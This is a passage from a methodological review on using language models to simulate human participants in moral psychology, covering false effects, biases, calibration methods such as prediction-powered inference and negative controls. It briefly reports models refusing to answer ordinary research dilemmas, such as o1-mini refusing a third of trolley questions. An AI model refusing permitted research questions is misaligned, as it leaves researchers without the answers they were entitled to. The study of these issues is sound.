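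The evidence is stronger against the two GPT models than against Llama and CENTAUR. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54. The correlations for Llama and CENTAUR were higher, but not significantly so after correction for multiple tests. However, a second test found that the rewording affected Llama and CENTAUR differently from people. None of the four was a leading model of its time, and larger models may be more sensitive to such changes.

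These failures are the opposite of the kiss effect, because people showed a large treatment effect and the models showed little or none. A null result from a model is therefore poor evidence that a moral finding is false, even when the model's average ratings match people's almost perfectly.

### CENTAUR and data from real participants

Binz and colleagues built CENTAUR specifically to simulate people, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They claim it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

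This kind of training uses what participants did rather than what papers concluded, so it should help exclude false findings, though not all of them. If a published effect arose by chance, it is still present in the participants' answers. A model trained on the 40 answers from the original kiss study would learn a little of the false effect.

It is not clear that CENTAUR's data include either kiss study, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. When a model is trained on raw responses, each study counts in proportion to its number of responses. If the training set included both the original study's answers and the 7,218 from Many Labs 2, the pooled figures would be about 47% and 51%, the same as in the replication alone. In ordinary text, the original study may count for more than its replication, because the weight depends on how often people wrote about each one. Training on responses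 should therefore dilute a false effect when the data include a large replication, but do little to reduce it when they include only the original.

Flexible analysis is a smaller problem for the same reason. If a researcher measured five outcomes and published the one that was significant, a dataset would favour that outcome only if it left out the other four.

CENTAUR started from Llama, which had already been trained on a great deal of text. Schröder and colleagues found that the two models' ratings correlated at 1.00 on the original acts and 0.92 on the reworded ones. At least on these moral items, training on 10 million responses hardly changed the model, so any false effect that Llama had absorbed could well have survived. Running the items that failed to replicate in Many Labs 2 would test this directly.

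### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues reply to such results by arguing that most studies have used only a few of the available techniques. Their best example is a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and put each transcript in a model's prompt. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. That is high accuracy for individual opinions, but it doesn't show how well the simulations predict treatment effects.

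Anthis and colleagues also blame some failures on how developers turn models into assistants. A model trained to avoid stereotypes may answer as if half of all chief executives were women, when about 90% of those at Fortune 500 companies are men. Training that makes a chatbot fairer or more agreeable can make it a worse simulator, and a model with less of that training might do better. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive.

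A more general defence comes from philosophy of science. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes reliabilism, the view that a record of accurate results can justify trusting a model even if nobody understands how it works. We rely on many instruments in this way. But a record built on well-replicated effects is little evidence of a model's accuracy on findings where people behave differently from what the literature reports.

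Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that when a model gives a surprising answer to a new moral scenario, only human data can show whether people would answer the same way or the model has reacted to something in the prompt that people would ignore. They add that a model reflects moral opinion over some past period, while opinion keeps changing, as American attitudes to gay rights did in the 2000s. Better models would not remove this problem unless developers kept retraining them on new human data.

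The two sides differ less on current practice than their papers' titles suggest. Dillion and colleagues propose that a model's answers should shift a researcher's beliefs only slightly. Harding and colleagues accept such small shifts but do not think they amount to replacing human participants.

Dillion and colleagues suggest using models to generate ideas, to try out questions, and to corroborate human results as an extra check on whether a finding would replicate. The third use could do harm if the finding is false. A team that had just obtained the kiss result from 40 people could put the item to GPT-4o, get the same pattern and take it as confirmation. The agreement would not be independent if the model had learned from the same literature, or from the same intuition that suggested the hypothesis. On the Many Labs 2 items, GPT-4o reproduced findings that failed to replicate almost as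 often as those that replicated.

### Moral effects that models enlarge

Moral psychology experiments mostly show models exaggerating effects found in people. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reports eight of these experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. In Knobe's study of the chairman, 82% of people called the harmful side effect intentional and 23% called the helpful one intentional, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always called the harmful one intentional and never the helpful one. The effect was significant in all four models, so a researcher who checked only its direction would count four successful replications.

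In another of the eight studies, people and GPT-4 judged whether deceiving someone was forbidden, permissible or obligatory, for instance telling a dying woman that her dead son is well. GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96 across nine versions. But in six of the nine, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, while between 10% and 40% of people departed from the expected answer in each version. GPT-4 was also less likely than people to call a deception obligatory when the truth would kill the listener. Almeida and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have steered the model on this point, but they have no data to show it.

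The researchers told the models to answer as an artificial intelligence, not as a person, which may have encouraged uniform answers. They had also chosen the studies for their importance and did not set out to include failed findings. The size of the exaggeration is still relevant to failed findings, because a model that turns a gap of 59 percentage points into one of 100 could also turn a trivial human difference into a clear-cut one.

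Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found something closer to a false effect. They compared the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on moral dilemmas with those of 285 people from a representative US sample. People often show *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would bring more good, but the models showed much more of it.

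The other result was a *yes–no bias*. The models tended to answer "no" however a question was phrased, so reversing the question could reverse their advice. In a second experiment, which included 474 people and used logically equivalent versions of the same dilemmas, the models showed both biases again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third experiment used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

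If the wording moves support equally far above and below its true level, a gap of 4.6 points can reverse a majority only when true support is within 2.3 points of 50%. A gap of 33.7 points can do so when true support is anywhere between about 33% and 67%, a range that includes most questions on which people seriously disagree.

The last experiment tested where the biases came from. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, while the version with only its initial training did not, and neither did CENTAUR. The models would have encountered published psychology during initial training, so they are unlikely to have picked up the yes–no bias from it. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from rewarding what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. Simulated participants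 can therefore show false moral effects for reasons unrelated to the replication crisis.

Recent studies are still testing how much models' moral judgments depend on presentation. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The models were so sensitive to such changes that Oh and Demberg rejected the conclusions of earlier comparisons with people. *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias intended to stay the same when the framing changes.

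The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked 1,000 times whether to push a man in front of a train to save others. GPT-4o never said yes. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, said yes in 40.1% of runs, said no in 19.4% and refused in 33.1%. In Many Labs 2, 17% of people found the push acceptable. The questions differed, since the models were advising a user, but neither model's answers alone would have predicted the human figure.

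Refusals also complicate comparisons between models and people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on dilemmas from earlier human studies. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard message asking it to choose anyway. This fills the gaps in the data, but those answers come from a different prompt than the one people received.

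Other recent studies have mixed results. *A moral Turing test*, from August 2026, reports that two old GPT-3.5 models reproduced the difference between harming someone personally and harming them at a distance. That effect is real in people, so reproducing it could reflect either human-like judgment or memory of the literature. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, used the trolley problem and similar dilemmas to test GPT as an aid to legal decisions, and found that its choices differed markedly from people's. Both results are compatible with a high correlation between model and human judgments of simple acts such as theft and rescue.

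### AI feedback in training

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values, depends on many moral judgments. Developers have traditionally paid people to rate a model's answers, then trained the model to give answers like those the raters preferred. Models now make some of these judgments.

According to Almeida and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude 2.1 on human ratings and also had the model criticise and revise its own answers against a written list of principles, then used the results for further training. Anthropic calls this method Constitutional AI. Google said it built some of Gemini's training data with a recipe loosely inspired by the same idea. Developers can also have a model compare two answers and treat its choice as they would a human rater's.

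Whether an absorbed false effect could alter the outcome depends on where the cue appears. The rest of this argument is inference, because none of these studies followed a failed finding through a training run. Suppose that a model prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c)))

where a and b are the scores that it would give the answers on their merits, and c is the extra pull of an irrelevant cue. If the cue raises both scores equally, it cancels out and c is zero. Suppose instead that it favours A and that c is 0.4. When the answers are equally good, the model now chooses A in 60% of comparisons instead of 50%. When A is already clearly better, with a − b = 2, the share rises only from 88% to 92%. False effects would matter most in close cases, which are also the ones where developers most need good judgment.

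Many of the failed findings could hardly affect a model's judgments of chatbot answers, because users seldom ask about a 1% chance of a kiss, and smells and handwashing are rare in their requests. Findings about who is involved in a story are more likely to have an effect, because users do mention people's sexuality, wealth and nationality. When a model compares two answers to the same request, such a cue applies to both, so its effect would cancel out unless it made one kind of answer look better, such as the one that assigns more blame. The effect can't cancel out this way when a model criticises a single answer.

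The yes–no bias seems a more immediate danger than any finding that failed to replicate. A model that leans towards "no" would approve too many answers if a principle had it check whether they are harmful, and reject too many if the principle had it check whether they are harmless. This has not been shown, because Cheung and colleagues tested dilemmas rather than criticisms of this kind. If chatbot training creates the bias, a chatbot that supplies feedback could also pass it on to the next model.

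### Simulated panels

A developer could also ask a panel of simulated participants what the public would consider right, though this use is much less well documented than AI feedback. Anthis and colleagues mention data from simulated people as a possible resource for training AI systems, but the moral panels described so far come mainly from psychology researchers who wanted to compare models with people.

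The makeup of a simulated panel would depend heavily on how the prompts describe its members. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models told to prioritize avoiding harm donated 39% less than models told to prioritize loyalty.

An item from Many Labs 2 shows how a false effect could change a panel's verdict. People rated how intentionally a director had encouraged couples to kiss through a video, and their ratings hardly depended on whether the couples were gay (d = −0.02). Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave higher ratings when the couples were gay (d = 0.46), while Park and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave lower ones (d = −0.58).

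Suppose that a developer wants its assistant to call an outcome intentional only if most people would. Suppose also that, when the couples are straight, 45% of a panel rate the encouragement high enough to count as intentional. If the ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both versions, the share for gay couples is

share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.45) + d)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The same formula gives very different results for the three groups:

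| Panel | Straight couples | Gay couples | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 44% | No |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 63% | Yes, to "intentional" |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 24% | No, but support almost halves |

With GPT-4o, the assistant would learn to describe the director's conduct as intentional because the couples were gay, whereas real people would have given the same verdict whether or not the couples were gay. Running the model more times would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the model's 63%. A developer who tested only the version with gay couples would see a clear majority and have no reason to doubt it.

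The 45% figure and the normal distribution are assumptions, and GPT-4o's effect comes from a single temperature setting. It is also uncertain whether the model learned the effect from the published study, but the conclusion is the same either way.

If the couples' sexuality has no bearing on whether the director acted intentionally, a panel that responds to it is wrong whether the goal is sound moral judgments or popular ones. A developer might prefer sound judgments to a copy of people's prejudices, and Almeida and colleagues ask whether models might sometimes judge better than people do, but neither point would excuse this error.

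### Moral benchmarks

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions that researchers use to score and compare models. In a moral benchmark, a model's judgment can replace a person's in the answer key or the grading.

In some benchmarks, people write the standard that models are scored against. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* describes one from October 2025 that more than 50 experts in moral philosophy helped build. An effect that a model has absorbed cannot change such a standard, though the experts may have their own beliefs about famous findings.

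In a benchmark on RIET Lab's blog, models read passages about moral questions and another model grades them. The grader checks each claim in an answer against a reference list and decides whether the two match. Its agreement with a human rater was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

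If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the pairs, a kappa of 0.52 means the grader and the human rater agreed on 76% of them.

If the grader had learned a false psychology finding, its grades would probably change little, because deciding whether two sentences make the same claim does not require moral judgment. Ordinary grading errors are a bigger concern. Ten of the twelve models scored between 0.43 and 0.51, so errors that favoured one model's style could change the ranking.

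Using a model's own verdicts as the answer key would do more damage. If GPT-4o's panel had supplied the answers for the two versions of the director's video, a model that treated gay and straight couples alike, as people do, would be marked wrong on one of them, and a model that shared GPT-4o's error would get full marks. An answer key drawn from a human study that later failed to replicate would have the same fault.

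## How to check a simulated result

A simulated effect is evidence about people only if the model shows real effects more often than false ones. To find out how strong the evidence is, divide the probability that the model shows an effect when it is real by the probability that it shows one when it is not. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, Λ. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after = odds before × Λ

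Someone who thinks an effect is 50% likely to be real starts with odds of 1 to 1. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 showed a significant effect in about 85% of cases where people had shown one and 68% of cases where they had not, so Λ = 0.85 / 0.68 = 1.25. A significant result from GPT-4 therefore raises the odds to 1.25 to 1, a probability of about 56%.

A null result from GPT-4 would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.15 / 0.32 ≈ 0.47, which would lower a 50% belief to about 32%.

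These rates count effects in either direction, but a researcher usually predicts a specific direction. GPT-4 reproduced 72.7% of the significant effects in the right direction, but we don't know which way its extra effects went. If half went the predicted way, Λ would be 0.727 / 0.34 ≈ 2.1, and the 50% belief would rise to 68%. If all did, Λ would be 1.07, and the belief would rise only to 52%.

The human results are also an imperfect guide to which effects are real. Suppose that 30% of the effects that were null in people are real and 10% of the significant ones are not. GPT-4's rates would then be about 88% for real effects and 60% for absent ones. Λ would be about 1.5, enough to raise a 50% belief to 60%.

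Saynova and colleagues' tests give very different ratios, because they rest on a handful of findings:

| Model | Shows the effect when people do | Shows the effect when people do not | Λ | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Cui and colleagues) | 85% | 68% | 1.25 | 56% |
| GPT-4o at temperature 1.0 (Saynova and colleagues) | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Mistral at temperature 1.0 (Saynova and colleagues) | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 2.86 | 74% |

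A single finding can change these ratios a lot. If Mistral had reproduced one more failed finding, its ratio would have halved to 1.43. The second row is therefore weak evidence that an effect in GPT-4o should make us doubt a finding.

Running the same model more times doesn't help, but running a second model does if its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio (Λ) of 1.25, would raise a 50% belief that the effect is real to 61%. However, models trained on similar text probably produce many of the same false effects.

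### Testing effects that should not appear

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues that scientists who use generative AI focus too much on how often a convincing result appears when it should, and too little on how often it appears when it should not. Its main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from brain activity. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of those that carry no detail from the brain. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 (95/90), so it is almost worthless as evidence. The test could instead be to use the reconstruction to pick the true image out of 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and one with no detail from the brain 1% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 90.

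Their remedy is to measure the denominator of the ratio with *negative controls*, cases in which the effect is known to be absent. For simulated participants, this means running the model through experiments in which people show no difference and counting how often the model shows one.

Findings that failed in very large replications are the obvious test cases. Thousands of people have answered the kiss item, so we know that any effect on them is tiny. But the model may have learned the original results, the failed replications or both, so these findings tell us more about how it responds to published claims than to new ones.

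Researchers can test a model on an invented effect, so that it has no published result to recall. The simplest control changes a detail that should not matter, such as whether the chairman in Knobe's story works on the third floor or the fifth. A model could pass this control easily, though, because nothing about the floor suggests a hypothesis. A harder control would look like a real psychology experiment, such as one testing whether people judge a theft less harshly after reading about an open window. Researchers would first have to run it on a large human sample, in case the effect is real. They could then use it on any model until the results of the control entered the training data.

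Another check is to run the same prompt as both conditions. About 5% of these comparisons should come out significant, and a much higher rate would indicate a mistake in the analysis. This check cannot detect whether a model is guessing hypotheses, because there is no hypothesis to guess when the conditions are identical.

The controls have to go through the same procedure as the experiment itself. If one analysis gives a false positive with probability γ, and a researcher tries m independent versions and reports the best, the probability of at least one false positive is

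1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ

Kamitani and Shirakawa give an illustration in which each wording of a prompt has a 2% chance of producing a false effect (γ = 0.02) and a researcher tries 20 wordings (m = 20). If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false effect is 33%. A researcher who rewords a prompt until an effect appears, but runs each control only once, would measure the 2% rate and miss the increase that comes from repeated tries.

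Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of setting up a simulated sample and found that they differed substantially in how well they matched human data, including the spread of answers and the correlations between questionnaires. Researchers should fix the model, temperature, participant descriptions and wording before running the controls, because a false-positive rate measured with one set-up may not hold for another.

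A model that never shows any effect would pass every negative control, so researchers also need positive controls, which are effects that have replicated well in people. Kamitani and Shirakawa usually treat the ratio's numerator as close to 1, but acknowledge that this approximation fails in fields such as psychology, where studies often miss real effects. It also fails for simulations, since models have missed many well-established effects.

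Suppose a model reproduces 14 of 20 real effects and also finds 3 of 20 effects that don't exist. The ratio of its true-positive rate to its false-positive rate is 0.70 / 0.15 ≈ 4.7, so a positive result would raise a 50% belief that an effect is real to 82%. But with only 20 nonexistent effects tested, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 3% to 38%. Even if the 70% were exact, the belief could end up between 65% and 96%.

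At temperature 1.0, Llama reproduced none of four findings that had failed to replicate, but four such controls are too few to establish that its false-positive rate is low. A model with a false-positive rate of 50% would reproduce none of the four about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a researcher would need to test 59 controls without a single false positive.

The false-positive rate also depends on which controls the researcher chose. A model might often show false effects in questions about blame but rarely in questions about money. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend reporting what kind of absent effect the rate refers to. They also recommend controls that match the real test in everything except the effect itself, though they concede that such controls are sometimes impossible to build.

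### Validating once and then trusting the model

Researchers more often show that a model matches people on some studies and then use it on others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this "validate-then-simulate" and classes it as a heuristic approach, because matching people on the first studies gives no statistical guarantee that the model will match them on the others. Some researchers extend the conclusion only to small variations of a game they have tested, while others extend it much further, as Binz and colleagues did with CENTAUR.

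The paper takes from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) two conditions that must hold for a model's answers to replace people's directly. First, the training data must not include the scenarios the researcher studies or wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise the model may do well on the validation studies because it has seen them, and worse elsewhere. Developers of the largest models seldom publish their training data, so in practice a researcher has to use a model with open training data or study only material that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

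The second condition is that replacing people's answers with the model's does not change the quantity being estimated. High accuracy does not ensure this. If a model's ratings on a seven-point scale are 0.2 too high in one group and 0.2 too low in the other, its average error is zero and its mean in each group is close to the human mean. But the treatment effect is off by 0.4 points, so the model would show an effect even where people show none.

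Estimates can be badly wrong even when a model's predictions are accurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When they used the labels in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

To check the second condition, that the model's errors leave the treatment effect unchanged, a researcher running a new experiment would have to know how people would answer, and a researcher who knew that would not need the simulation.

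Researchers can partly get round the first condition by testing the model on a random sample. Manning and Horton listed every version of a game they wanted to study, drew some at random and compared the model's answers with people's. Because the sample was random, the model's accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some versions. This works only when researchers can write out the full list in advance, and it measures how accurately the model predicts answers, not how accurately it estimates treatment effects.

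### Correcting the model with human answers

The alternative is *statistical calibration*, in which researchers run the experiment on some people and use their answers to remove the model's bias. The best-known method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). It works as follows for the average answer in one condition:

1. Recruit n people and record their answers.
2. Give the model each person's profile and the same question, and record its prediction for that person.
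3. Collect the model's predictions for a much larger number, N, of other profiles from the same population.
4. Adjust the human average by the difference between the two averages of predictions.

In symbols,

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F̄_N − F̄_n)

Ȳ is the average human answer, F̄_n is the model's average prediction for the same people, and F̄_N is its average prediction for the larger group. The weight λ controls how much the predictions count, and at λ = 0 they have no effect.

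For a treatment effect, apply the formula to each condition and subtract. In this invented example, people rate how acceptable an act is from 1 to 7, and half of them first read that they have just washed their hands:

| | Handwashing sentence | No sentence | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of 100 people per condition | 4.60 | 4.50 | 0.10 |
| Predictions for the same people | 5.00 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
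| Predictions for 5,000 other profiles per condition | 4.90 | 4.10 | 0.80 |
| PPI estimate, λ = 1 | 4.50 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| PPI estimate, λ = 0.5 | 4.55 | 4.53 | 0.03 |

A researcher who used the model alone would report an effect of 0.80. PPI removes the model's bias because it is the same in both sets of predictions and cancels when one set is subtracted from the other.

Only information about the sample remains. In the handwashing condition, the model's average prediction is 0.10 higher for the 100 participants than for the larger group. The participants' profiles are therefore those of slightly lenient raters, so with λ = 1 the formula lowers their average by 0.10. In the other condition, the profiles are those of slightly harsh raters, so the formula raises the average by 0.05.

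*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) shows how to plan experiments around this method. It treats people as the gold standard and the model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. It defines the PPI correlation, a measure of how well the predictions can stand in for people, and uses it to calculate how many extra participants the predictions are worth. A researcher can then choose the mix of people and predictions that gives the required precision for the least money.

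With a fixed λ, the estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the study, however biased the model is, if the people and the extra profiles come from the same population and the model was not trained on these participants' answers. For a treatment effect, the people must also have been assigned to conditions at random.

A method that is right on average is not necessarily closer to the truth in any one study. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example with made-up data in which the true effect is 0.30. The 200 human answers alone give an estimate of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.13. A version of PPI that estimates λ from the data gives 0.36, with a standard error of 0.10. Another version, which uses each person's predicted answers in both conditions, gives 0.18 with roughly the same standard error. Its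 confidence interval just includes zero, so a researcher using it would report a null result for a real effect.

PPI removes the model's bias but not the bias from selectively publishing significant results. If a team combined GPT-4o's predictions with the answers of the 40 people in the original kiss study, the estimate would still depend mainly on those 40 answers. The team would need new participants to test whether the finding is true.

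### When calibration saves little

How much PPI saves depends on the correlation, ρ, between people's answers and the model's predictions for the same people. With the best λ, n people are worth

n / (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

people without predictions. If N is very large, a correlation of 0.3 makes 100 people worth 110, and 0.5 makes them worth 133. To halve the number of participants, a researcher needs a correlation of about 0.71.

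This correlation is measured across individuals within a condition. Dillion and colleagues calculated their 0.95 from average ratings of different acts, so it doesn't show whether the model can predict which people will judge more harshly. If a model gives the same answer for every participant, F̄_n and F̄_N are equal, so the correction is zero and the model contributes nothing.

Gains in precision on real data have been small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predictions. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and even unlimited predictions would have raised the equivalent to only about 11,400 decisions. Another project applied PPI to two large surveys with 100 human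 responses, and the gain was at most 14%.

Better models should improve these figures, but only up to a limit. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, points out that people in psychology experiments often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict that variation. She expects larger savings when models label text, because human labellers usually agree more.

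With few participants, the predictions can make the estimate less precise. The original form of PPI gives the predictions full weight (λ = 1), which adds noise if they are poor. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best λ from the human data, and its inventors wrote that it would always improve on human data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. A small sample gives a poor estimate of λ, and the resulting error can outweigh the benefit of using the predictions.

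For answers that follow a normal distribution, and an unlimited supply of predictions, they find that the correlation must exceed

1 / √(n − 2)

which is 0.24 with 20 people and 0.10 with 100. This version uses the same answers to choose λ and to calculate the estimate, which introduces some bias and can make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids the bias but raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.14. At the correlation implied by the moral dilemmas, a researcher with 20 people would gain essentially nothing.

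van Loon and Kanopka advise that any positive correlation helps, which is true only when the sample is large enough. Their planning example is also optimistic. With $5,000 to spend, $5 per person and one cent per prediction, their software recommends 970 people and two predictions for each of 7,500 other profiles. The expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people alone, as if the budget had bought about 1,900 people. But in the made-up data behind this plan, the predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other, about twice the figure implied by the moral dilemmas.

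Calibration is most useful for large, expensive studies, where a 10% saving is worth having. For a small study, the human participants needed to estimate the model's bias may be enough to answer the question without the model.

### Choosing which findings to replicate

Researchers can avoid these conditions by using simulations only to decide what to test on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* suggests using them to choose which studies to replicate. A team would simulate many published studies, see which effects fail to appear or look unstable, and retest those on people first. Replications are expensive and most findings never get one, so even a rough guide could be valuable.

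Simulation can help researchers choose which findings to replicate, but it misses many false ones because models reproduce too many effects. If half of 200 published findings were false, and GPT-4 reproduced 85% of the real effects and 68% of the false ones, it would fail to reproduce 15 real effects and 32 false ones. Researchers who then tried to replicate those 47 findings would be testing a group in which 68% were false, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. But the other 68 false findings would pass the simulation check.

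The true figure could be worse, because Cui and colleagues' 68% comes from effects originally reported as null. A false finding published as a success may pass more often, since the model has a published result to reproduce. In Saynova and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o reproduced 43% of the findings that had replicated and 38% of those that had not. At those rates, it would fail to reproduce 119 of the 200 findings. These would go forward for replication, and only 52% of them would be false.

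If a model recalls published results, screening by simulation would be least reliable for the best-known findings. A simulation is especially likely to reproduce a false effect that textbooks have repeated for decades, though such effects are among the most useful to retest. Training a model to avoid prejudiced answers could also make a sound study of discrimination look unlikely to replicate.

Using simulations to screen new hypotheses has a similar problem. Most effects in social science are small, so a modest bias in the model can create or reverse one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites work by Manning and colleagues in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures involved smaller effects.

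The paper suggests that laboratories report how they used simulations to choose their studies, along with the human results. These reports would give both rates in the likelihood ratio only if laboratories also tested some of the findings that looked safe in simulation. If they replicated only the doubtful ones, they would never learn how many false findings had passed the simulation.
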